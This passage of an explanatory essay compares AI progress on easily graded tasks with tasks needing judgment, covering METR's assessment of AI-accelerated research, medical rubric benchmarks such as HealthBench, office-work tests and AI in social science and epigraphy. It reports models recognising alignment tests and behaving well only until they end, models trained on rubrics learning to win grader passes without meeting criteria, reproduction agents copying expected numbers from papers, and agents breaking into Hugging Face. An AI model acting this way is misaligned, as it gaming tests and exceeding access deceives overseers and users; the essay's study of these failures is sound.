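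The formula assumes that each advance needs a fixed amount of judgment, but running many experiments quickly can reduce that amount. One Anthropic researcher told METR of promising directions found because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Ten years ago, a research team might have had to argue about which of the ten to try, but now it can have an AI try them all and compare the scores. This works when the team has a test it trusts that can quickly show whether an idea is good. It doesn't help with questions such as whether the test measures the right thing, which was the subject of METR's evaluation-design task.

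On 30 November METR described a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, to measure what people and models achieve together. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The design compares models fairly because everyone works on the same problem. But participants needed judgment only about methods, because METR had already chosen the problem and the script's running time determined the result.

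### How much the Anthropic finding can support

Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence. Anthropic redacted the parts that METR found most important. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the material was proprietary and could help competitors. He agreed with many of the conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", and even METR's Ajeya Cotra, who finds the situation alarming, called for far more and better evidence.

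The philosopher Toby Ord made the most substantial criticism of the public evidence. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that when Ord allows for this jump, progress in the scores is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. That may be true, but readers would then have to trust METR about evidence they can't see.

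Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace. The unreleased internal models make that explanation much harder to believe, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Against this, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

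Whatever the true number is, it comes from tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) has the same limitation. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, but left open whether progress had sped up on tasks that are harder to verify. Scores can also understate progress. METR observes that AI's mathematics scores have not risen much faster than before, even though models have begun to solve Millennium Prize Problems.

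Ord argues more broadly that abilities nobody can check follow a lower curve than checkable ones, while Anthropic describes improvement across the board. These accounts can fit together, because judgment could be improving and still lag behind. It might improve at the same rate from a lower starting point, reaching each level a fixed number of months after the checkable abilities do. Or it might improve more slowly, and the gap would keep growing.

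The available evidence doesn't decide between the two shapes. Performance on METR's evaluation-design task was low but improved markedly within a year, which fits the first. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work fits the second, but his 80% horizon also reflects unclear requests and broken tools. Nobody has measured research judgment over several years, as METR has measured coding. Until someone does, rapid progress in coding is poor evidence for either fast or slow progress in research judgment.

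### Whether safety research falls behind

If AI is better at checkable tasks than at tasks that need judgment, the consequences would be serious if this also made it better at increasing AI's capabilities than at making AI safe. Much capability research can be measured by a test score, but alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has to deal with failures nobody has seen yet and models that may behave differently once they are in use.

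A model that recognizes an alignment test can also behave well just until the test ends. Most tests of ability lack this weakness, because a model that recognizes a mathematics test, for example, still has to solve the problems. In a METR note of 16 November 2026, *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell which kind they are facing. A good score on an alignment evaluation may therefore become weaker evidence of alignment as models improve.

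Some safety problems have a measurable target, and AI can already work on those. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, from August 2026, worked on failures that could be measured. Success on such problems is good evidence that AI can help with the part of safety research that resembles capability research. It is much weaker evidence that AI can help with the rest, such as deciding which undiscovered failures to look for or whether to believe a reassuring result.

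People can also supply that judgment, and OpenAI has assigned more of them to do so. OpenAI reports that the documented working weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. New staff and transfers from other work both contributed, and growth quickened after July, when the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The increase measures effort rather than results, and it doesn't show that safety is harder to automate, since the company had an obvious reason to want more safety work.

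Adding people to work on safety may only be enough to keep up with faster progress in AI. If a company's models improved twice as fast while the time its staff spent on safety rose by 77%, staff would spend about 11% less time on safety for each step in ability. Those two figures come from different companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the calculation describes neither of them. But the same reasoning applies to any laboratory where AI speeds up the work that can be scored and people still have to do the rest.

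## Medicine and office work: professional judgment broken into gradable parts

Developers can score some work that depends on judgment by breaking the judgment into parts. Experts write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and a model grader decides which criteria an answer meets. The weighted sum becomes a test score or a training reward. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls rubric grading the leading approach to assessing language models in medicine.

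### An invented rubric

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their elderly father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, fell this morning and hit his head. He seems fine, and they ask what to do. The table grades three answers against four invented criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises going to hospital today, because warfarin makes bleeding in the brain more likely | +7 | Met | Met | Met |
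| Lists signs that call for an ambulance, such as vomiting or confusion | +5 | Met | Met | Met |
| Asks how he fell | +3 | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Recommends ibuprofen or aspirin, which can worsen bleeding | −6 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| **Score** | | **0.40** | **0.80** | **0.80** |

The score is the sum of the points for every criterion the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive points, which is 15 here. Answer A gets (7 + 5 − 6) / 15 = 0.40.

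Answers B and C have the same score, but C also includes advice to the family to stop the warfarin for two weeks. The father presumably takes it because he is at risk of a clot, so a doctor would consider this advice dangerous. No criterion covers the advice, so the grader has no basis for deducting points.

Adding up points also lets strengths in one part of an answer make up for gaps in another. An answer that lists the warning signs and asks about the fall, but never suggests going to hospital, would score 8/15, or 0.53. That is higher than answer A's score, even though A gave the most important advice.

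### HealthBench and its grader

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known medical benchmark of this kind, in May 2025. Jason Wei, who proposed the "verifier's law", helped develop it. Liu and Liu (2025) report in *Dissecting HealthBench* that 262 physicians across 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points.

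Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some HealthBench conversations were synthetic and others came from people trying to make models fail. Liu and Liu note that most are synthetic, so they may lack the odd phrasing and changes of subject typical of real patients. A quarter of the conversations contain 18 words or fewer.

The grader is another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1. To test it, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases.

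OpenAI measured the grader's agreement with physicians using macro F1. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict and how often it gives that verdict when it should. As *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, macro F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met" with equal weight, however common each verdict is. The physicians' verdict was "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of their verdicts but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

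GPT-4.1, used as the grader, scored 0.71. It agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as physicians' agreement with each other. By this measure, it grades about as well as a doctor, but doctors themselves often disagree.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the physicians' disagreement. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so differences in strictness between physicians accounted for little of it. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance.

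Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds that doctors disagreed when grading, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Doctors can apparently agree on how an answer should handle an open medical question, but disagree more when they have to guess at facts the patient left out. Describing cases more fully might therefore make grading more consistent, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

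### Equal scores, different medicine

Farrow and colleagues tested how often rubrics miss an error like the one in answer C. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 model gave to benchmark questions and used another model to insert one medical error into each, leaving the rest unchanged. They graded both versions against the benchmark's rubric. In one pair, the altered answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose and received essentially the same score as the original.

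Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. The researchers calculated the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half, so random guessing would give 0.5. HealthBench did best, with 0.599. A rubric that ranked 30% of pairs correctly, tied on 60% and ranked 10% incorrectly would get about the same score. A later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, was near chance, perhaps because it has only about two criteria per question.

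Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. Dosage errors were among those the reviewers agreed about most and the rubrics detected least often.

Rubrics worked better when a criterion stated the exact fact that the error changed. In a separate test, removing such criteria raised the share of ties on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%. But nobody can list in advance every wrong number an answer might contain. Farrow and colleagues also tried using web searches to check each claim in pairs that the rubric had scored equally. This caught about 78% of the inserted errors but also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified that the originals were error-free.

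The way physicians word a criterion can also change the score. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) studied criteria that combine several requirements. If a criterion is worth 6 points for mentioning "at least one of" three warning signs, an answer that mentions one sign gets all 6. If the criterion were split into three worth 2 points each, the same answer would get 2. Splitting such criteria and regrading the same answers lowered scores in the affected conversations by up to 15.9 points out of 100. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores, because answers could then earn partial credit.

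Neither version is necessarily wrong, since the physician may have meant that one sign was enough. The ranking of the six models didn't change. Rubric scores may therefore be better for comparing models than for deciding whether one is good enough to use.

The weights involve judgment too. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark based on clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another and no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. Basing the weights on guidelines would make them easier to defend, but guidelines can't cover everything that matters in a conversation with a frightened patient.

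### Training against a rubric

Training can use any score from a rubric as a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the special case in which the rubric has one criterion that a program can check. A rubric with more criteria gives the model more to learn from, because it can rank attempts that would all fail a single check.

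Their method has three steps:

1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.
2. The model in training, with 7 billion parameters, answers the question 16 times.
3. GPT-4o-mini grades the answers against the criteria, and GRPO turns the grades into updates.

On HealthBench, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on plain marks from 1 to 10. It also did 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, which suggests the benefit extends beyond tests graded by rubric.

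A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and others for testing. It helps to separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of having a good answer to compare with:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Marks from a grader that saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Marks guided by a model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
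| Marks guided by a model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Marks guided by a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the grader a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Human-written rubrics did no better than model-written ones based on reference answers, although companies pay experts to write such criteria. In all three rubric rows, including the most successful version, the grader read the criteria and then gave one overall mark instead of adding up the weights, so the grading still relied partly on overall judgment.

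GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the main test, so some of the reported gain may come from answers that this model passes too easily. Three of the same researchers, all at the data company Scale AI, later worked on a study of this problem, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In it, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger grader and had three much more capable models check the results.

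The researchers looked at the criteria that the grader newly marked as met during each stretch of training. When GPT-4o-mini graded answers to medical questions, all three checking models rejected 39% of these new passes (by weight) early in training and 65% by the end. The model was increasingly learning to get passes from the grader without meeting the criteria. Often an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. With the stronger grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

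The models trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader improved at first. On HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, the medical model's score peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, losing a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the stronger grader finished at 0.316.

A stronger grader can't add what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from before and after training with the stronger grader. When the three checking models had the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers to 85.8% of the medical questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the *untrained* model's answers to 78.4%. These are the changes in their marks, on a scale from 1 to 7, when they judged without the rubric:

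| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

After training, the model's answers were 2.8 times as long. About 90% of the weight in the training rubrics was for things an answer should include, and under 9% was for errors or other things it should avoid. An expert can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every false or irrelevant statement that a model might add. A small model that keeps adding statements will gain points for some of them and lose few when others are wrong.

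This is close to what Christiano feared, a system that gets better at the measurable part of a goal while getting worse at the goal itself. But language models, not doctors, compared the two sets of answers. When grading without the rubric, they were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes. Those instructions are sensible, but they put the longer answers at a disadvantage. The same training improved the answers by HealthBench's physician-written criteria.

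The choice of scoring formula matters less than it appears to. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula also awards points for avoiding a penalty, so Answer A would get 12 of 21 possible points, or 0.57, and an empty answer would get 6 of 21. But GRPO removes the difference between the formulas when it rescales each group's scores, so every advantage stays the same. Larger penalties would change what the model learns, but only for errors that someone has written down.

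Researchers have proposed other remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some of the criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Rubrics can also work alongside exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining verifiers for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

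### From a model's answer to a person's decision

Even an excellent answer helps only if the person who receives it acts on it sensibly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomized study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, then chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

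The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

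| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

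Information was lost at several points in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, depending on the model. They also suggested wrong conditions, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. When two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

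The usual tests were of little use in predicting this. For some scenarios, the models answered more than 80% of related medical exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the scenario right. Simulated patients played by GPT-4o did better than real people, and their results were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard.

The 94.9% may slightly overstate the models' ability. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions had an advantage, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The participants were also not ill, and someone with a real headache might answer a chatbot's questions about it better than someone who had only read a paragraph describing one. The models date from 2024, before reasoning models were common, and today's may be much better at asking for missing details.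 Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models would close or widen the gap between how well a model does alone and how well people do with its help.

HealthBench covers part of this problem, because some of its criteria reward a model for asking about missing context. Physicians disagreed about this kind of answer in 30% of cases, more often than about any other kind. The benchmark grades the model's question but not what the patient says next or decides to do.

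### Office work: the file and the whole project

Office work raises the same problem of how much of a job to test. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built *GDPval* from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task is self-contained, with a clear request and a finished piece of work to hand in. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When GDPval was launched, the best models were approaching the professionals in quality, and performance had been rising at a roughly steady rate.

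The comparison has experts judge quality as a whole, so they can prefer one report to another for reasons that nobody put on a list. But it is expensive to repeat. OpenAI also offers an automated grader, which again raises the question of how well a model's ratings match an expert's.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses larger tasks, each a whole project that a freelancer had completed for pay. An AI agent passes if a reasonable client would accept its work. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Today's leading models are all newer than that result, so it is more useful for comparing the two tests than for judging what AI can do now.

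Two tests published within weeks of each other thus gave very different impressions of the same generation of AI. Scoring explains part of the difference. Suppose an AI gets each of a project's 20 parts right 90% of the time. A rubric with one equally weighted criterion per part would give it an average score of 0.90. But if the client needs every part to be right, and the mistakes are independent, only about 12% of the projects will be acceptable. The kind of work also matters. Many freelance projects involve video, 3D models or technical drawings, so an agent can fail because it handles those files badly, even if its judgment is sound.

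### What the parts leave out

Deciding what needs doing can be the hardest part of office work, but a test task begins after someone has made that decision. Suppose a manager asks for a forecast of the company's cash for the next six months. A rubric can include criteria for working formulas, correct totals and a readable chart. A good accountant might first ask whether the bank has renewed the loan that falls due in March, because if it hasn't, the company's priority is finding a new lender. The rubric's writer could add a criterion about the loan, but only after noticing the problem.

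Models did better on GDPval when they received more context. A long-serving employee already knows much of this context, such as which client always pays late or which figures the director distrusts. Test designers have to write it into the task, so they do part of the work of finding out what is relevant.

Qualities without a clear line between pass and fail are also easy to lose. For *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians reviewed the rubrics of 200 HealthBench cases and kept only criteria that an answer could clearly meet or fail. They discarded matters of style such as conciseness, and eight cases had no criteria left. This made the grading more reliable, but conciseness was also the quality that fell furthest in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. It may be more than a matter of style to a worried reader who has to find one urgent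 instruction in a very long answer.

Responsibility is even harder to capture in a list of grading criteria. A doctor who is unsure about a dose can call the patient the next day, and will have to answer for it if the patient is harmed. Liu and Liu point out that HealthBench's short conversations leave out follow-up visits and handovers between specialists. When the score is a weighted sum, enough good points can also offset a serious error. Developers can prevent this only for faults they specify in advance, by giving zero to any answer that contains one, as Step 3.5 Flash's developers did for fabricated citations.

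The best counterargument is that unaided professional judgment also has serious faults, and explicit criteria expose them. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists agreed on 75% of breast biopsies, but on only 48% of the borderline ones. A patient who sees one pathologist never learns that another would have disagreed. In Bean and colleagues' study, most people chose the wrong level of care whether or not they had a chatbot, and the researchers could tell only because doctors had written down the right answers beforehand.

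Doctors' answers don't score especially well on criteria set by doctors, so if the criteria describe good care, the answers leave out a lot of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians.

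The physicians may also have written shorter answers, as busy doctors do, and lost points for leaving out what a colleague would already know. Farrow and colleagues found that rubric scores on this same benchmark were little better than chance at distinguishing an answer with an inserted error from the original. The model's lead is therefore good evidence that it covers more of what physicians ask for, but weak evidence that it makes fewer mistakes.

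A study in Kenya avoided some of these problems by keeping the experts as graders. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases from local practice. Panels of physicians rated the answers without knowing who had written them, using a five-point scale for each of 11 broad headings, including accuracy, safety and suitability for the setting. A physician who noticed a dangerous dose could lower the safety score even if nobody had foreseen that mistake. But the panels had to read every answer, which would be far too slow for the hundreds of thousands of attempts in a training run.

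## Social science and the humanities compared with the formal sciences

Academic disciplines settle questions differently, so comparing them is another way to test whether AI helps most where checking is easy. A computer can check a formal proof, while historians may argue about a text for generations. The table compares four kinds of result, with rough times and costs, and its last row gives a case in which AI helped.

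| | Proof | Laboratory finding | Effect of a policy | Interpretation of a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to check | Seconds to hours if formal, days to years if not | Weeks to years | Hours to rerun the analysis, years to study a similar policy elsewhere | Hours to read, sometimes decades to debate |
| Cost | Computing or experts' time | Equipment, materials and staff | Low for a rerun, high for new data | Experts' time |
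| Agreement among experts | Nearly complete | High once other laboratories get the same result | High on the arithmetic, often low on the cause | Often low, though some readings are plainly wrong |
| AI-assisted case | The quasi-Riemann hypothesis | AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures | The effect of DACA, a US immigration programme, on employment | No clear case, though Aeneas finds related Latin texts for historians |

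A laboratory can check AlphaFold's prediction of a protein's structure by experiment. Experts would trust the result, but the experiment is too slow and expensive to repeat for every attempt in a training run. AlphaFold instead learned from structures that laboratories had already worked out.

### AI in the natural sciences

If AI draws researchers towards questions that suit it, their work should cover a narrower range of topics. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, published in Nature in 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for this narrowing in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. They trained a language model to recognize from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. It identified 310,957 (0.75%), and its labels agreed well with experts' labels on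 a sample (an F1 score of 0.875).

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it could expect to lead their first project after 7.33 years instead of 8.70. Productive people may adopt new tools sooner, which could explain some of the difference. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

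To measure the range of topics, they used a model that turns each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured how far each batch spread. The typical batch of AI papers spread 4.63% less than that of other papers. The narrowing appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of their subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with each other, which suggests that many researchers were working separately on the same popular results.

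The 4.63% is a difference between AI papers and other papers, and fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so science as a whole can't have shrunk by that much. Some of the difference may come from shared vocabulary, since two papers that both describe a neural network will look somewhat alike even if one is about rocks and the other about tumours.

On this evidence, data availability explains the narrowing better than checkability does. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with abundant data and was almost unrelated to how much funding or attention a topic already received. They did not test checkability, and much of the AI in their corpus was older machine learning that finds patterns in data and was not trained with RLVR.

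The two explanations are hard to separate because the same data are often used to train a model and to check its answers. AlphaFold's developers, for example, used known protein structures for both. Hao and colleagues excluded mathematics and history, which would have made the test better because each field has either plentiful data or reliable checks, but not both. Mathematics has excellent checks and needs little data from the outside world, while history has enormous archives but few agreed answers.

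### Rerunning a published analysis

Much of social science is statistical, and a computer can check some of that work. Researchers distinguish reproducing a result, which uses the original data, from replicating it with new data. Reproduction shows whether the reported numbers follow from the data and methods, but not whether the finding is true.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents by giving them the data and code behind 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, got 93.4% of 221 tasks right, and every task right for 78.0% of the papers. For OpenAI's Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%. Codex often got stuck on missing software or on file locations that existed only on the original author's computer.

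These figures don't measure how much of social science is reproducible, because the researchers kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognized all ten impossible tasks, but when they were also given the published paper, Claude Code recognized the problem in only 19 of 30 attempts (63.3%). Alizadeh and colleagues think the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper. They also found that subtle changes in the instructions could push agents to search for an analysis that matched the published result.

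In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by withholding the code. They gave agents the data and a description of the methods, with all results removed, and had them write the analysis code. They tested the agents on 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced. The three best agents' estimates had the same sign as the originals 85% to 91% of the time. Another AI agent attributed most of the errors to papers that had not described their methods fully. If that diagnosis is right, agents could show authors what they have left out before publication.

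It is less clear whether AI improves on people at this work. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams in Assessing Research* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of people using AI assessed reproducibility better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams working without AI. The project had several hundred authors and must have taken a long time to run and publish, so it probably used weaker systems than the agents above.

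### Defending a causal claim

A correct calculation can still give the wrong answer about a policy. DACA protects some people who came to the United States as children from deportation and lets them work legally. To estimate its effect on employment, an economist might compare eligible people with similar people who were slightly too old to qualify. Suppose full-time employment rose from 60% to 66% in the eligible group and from 62% to 64% in the older group:

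estimated effect = (66 − 60) − (64 − 62) = 4 percentage points

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without DACA, employment would have risen by 2 points in both groups. But the programme began in 2012, during the recovery from a deep recession, and younger workers might have gained jobs faster anyway. If the eligible group would have gained 5 points without DACA, the policy's real effect was 1 point. Software can check the subtraction, but nobody can observe what eligible people would have done without the policy. Economists can check whether employment in the two groups moved together before 2012, which can make the assumption more or less believable but can't prove it.

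Serafin Grundl, an economist at the Federal Reserve, compared how people and AI handled this question. According to RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), 146 human teams and three AI systems received the same data and instructions. They did the task three times, with less freedom each time to choose their methods. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), reports that people and AI had similar median estimates, but people produced more extreme estimates.

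The AI systems may have produced fewer extreme estimates because they made fewer blunders, or because many copies of a few models share the same tendencies, while 146 teams bring different ideas. Nobody knows DACA's true effect, so the spread of the estimates can't show which explanation is right.

Grundl also had AI models review the submissions, and they ranked the human teams last. The order was the same whichever model did the reviewing, so a model's preference for its own work doesn't explain the ranking, though a preference that the models share might.

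An economist can usually defend several choices of comparison group, time period and control variables. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, warns that AI agents make it quick and easy to search through them. This raises the risk of false findings. If a policy has no effect, each analysis still has a 5% chance of passing the usual test of statistical significance. Among 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but readers who see only the one that passed cannot correct for the others.

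Shin proposes testing the chosen method on data that the agent did not use in its search. This works well for his example, economic forecasting, because the actual figures eventually arrive. It helps less with DACA. New data can expose a lucky result, but if younger workers were going to gain jobs faster anyway, the new data will contain the same bias.

### Economics papers written by AI

Project APE, at the University of Zurich, lets AI choose the question as well. The system looks for a policy worth studying, collects public data, runs the analysis and writes the paper. Big Muddy Blog's *An end-to-end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) explains that a language model then compares pairs of papers, some by AI and some from leading journals, without being told which are which.

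By April 2026 the human papers were winning 82.9% of these comparisons. In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) investigated why, using 912 AI papers and 41 human ones. To judge the ideas alone, Li had a model summarize each paper's question and approach in 120 to 150 words. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, then estimated the chance that the idea was exceptional. A fourth model read the full papers and graded how well each idea was carried out.

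| | AI papers | Human papers | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of an exceptional idea | 16.5% | 47.1% | 2.23 |
| Execution, out of 5 | 3.84 | 4.38 | 0.90 |

Li concludes that ideas account for about 71% of the difference in quality. AI papers did about as well as human papers at robustness checks, which rerun an analysis under different choices. They did worst at explaining why a policy had its effect. The competence claim predicts this, since robustness checks are mostly computation, while an explanation has to persuade other economists.

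The 71% figure equals 2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90). The two gaps are on different scales, so the figure doesn't show that better ideas would have won 71% of the lost comparisons. The human sample also gave people an advantage, because the models had learned what top journals publish and every human paper had already appeared in one. A comparison with economists' ordinary working papers would probably show a smaller gap in ideas.

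The AI papers were also much less varied in method. About 74% used difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers. Training may favour a familiar method, but Li points out that APE searches for policy changes, which suit this method particularly well. A pipeline with different instructions might produce more variety. *HLER* (2026), which describes a system that keeps people involved, links APE's full automation to invented hypotheses and too few checks on whether a study is feasible.

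Li's evaluation used no human referees, which matters because AI judges have known faults. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) collected 27,090 AI evaluations of economics papers while varying details such as the author's gender and university. The model could tell good papers from bad ones, but its judgments were biased. APE's blind comparisons should prevent that bias, but they can't show whether an economist would find a paper's question worth asking.

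### Restoring and dating Latin inscriptions

Part of a historian's work has answers that a program can check. Aeneas, which Google DeepMind developed with historians and released in July 2025, fills gaps in damaged Latin inscriptions, estimates their date and place of origin, and finds similar texts. The team trained it on a collection of more than 176,000 inscriptions (Google DeepMind, *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past*, 2025).

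Researchers can test how well a system restores damaged inscriptions by hiding letters that they already know. Many Roman epitaphs begin with "Dis Manibus", a dedication to the spirits of the dead. If researchers hide the last four letters of the phrase, a system trained on thousands of epitaphs should restore them easily. A missing personal name is much harder to restore, because several names of the right length may fit.

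For gaps of up to ten characters, Aeneas's top 20 suggestions included the right text 73% of the time, or 58% when the length of the gap was unknown. It chose the right Roman province out of 62 in 72% of cases and came within 13 years of historians' dates. Predicting the Past's *Aeneas* reports that historians working alone named the right province 27.0% of the time and were off by 31.3 years on average. They worked under a time limit, and most epigraphers (people who study inscriptions) specialize in one region or period, so the historians' results probably understate what a specialist could do with a familiar text.

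Twenty-three historians tried Aeneas on 60 inscriptions. Trevor Evans, a historian at Macquarie University, reports in *AI for the ancient world* (2025) that they found the parallels it suggested a useful starting point in 90% of cases. Historians using Aeneas did better at restoring and placing texts than historians or Aeneas alone. Evans nevertheless thinks restoration is probably the least useful feature for research. When the missing text is really lost, nobody can compare the suggestion with the original, and a careless reader may treat a fluent guess as evidence.

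Dating has a similar limit, because the answer key is made up of historians' conclusions. The team gave Aeneas the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his achievements, whose date scholars have long disputed. Aeneas produced a small probability peak around 10 to 1 BCE and a larger one around 10 to 20 CE, matching the two main theories. Yannis Assael, who co-led the project, called this "a new way of modeling historical uncertainty" in Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*. The peaks express the disagreement in numbers, but historians still have to decide which evidence should count for more.

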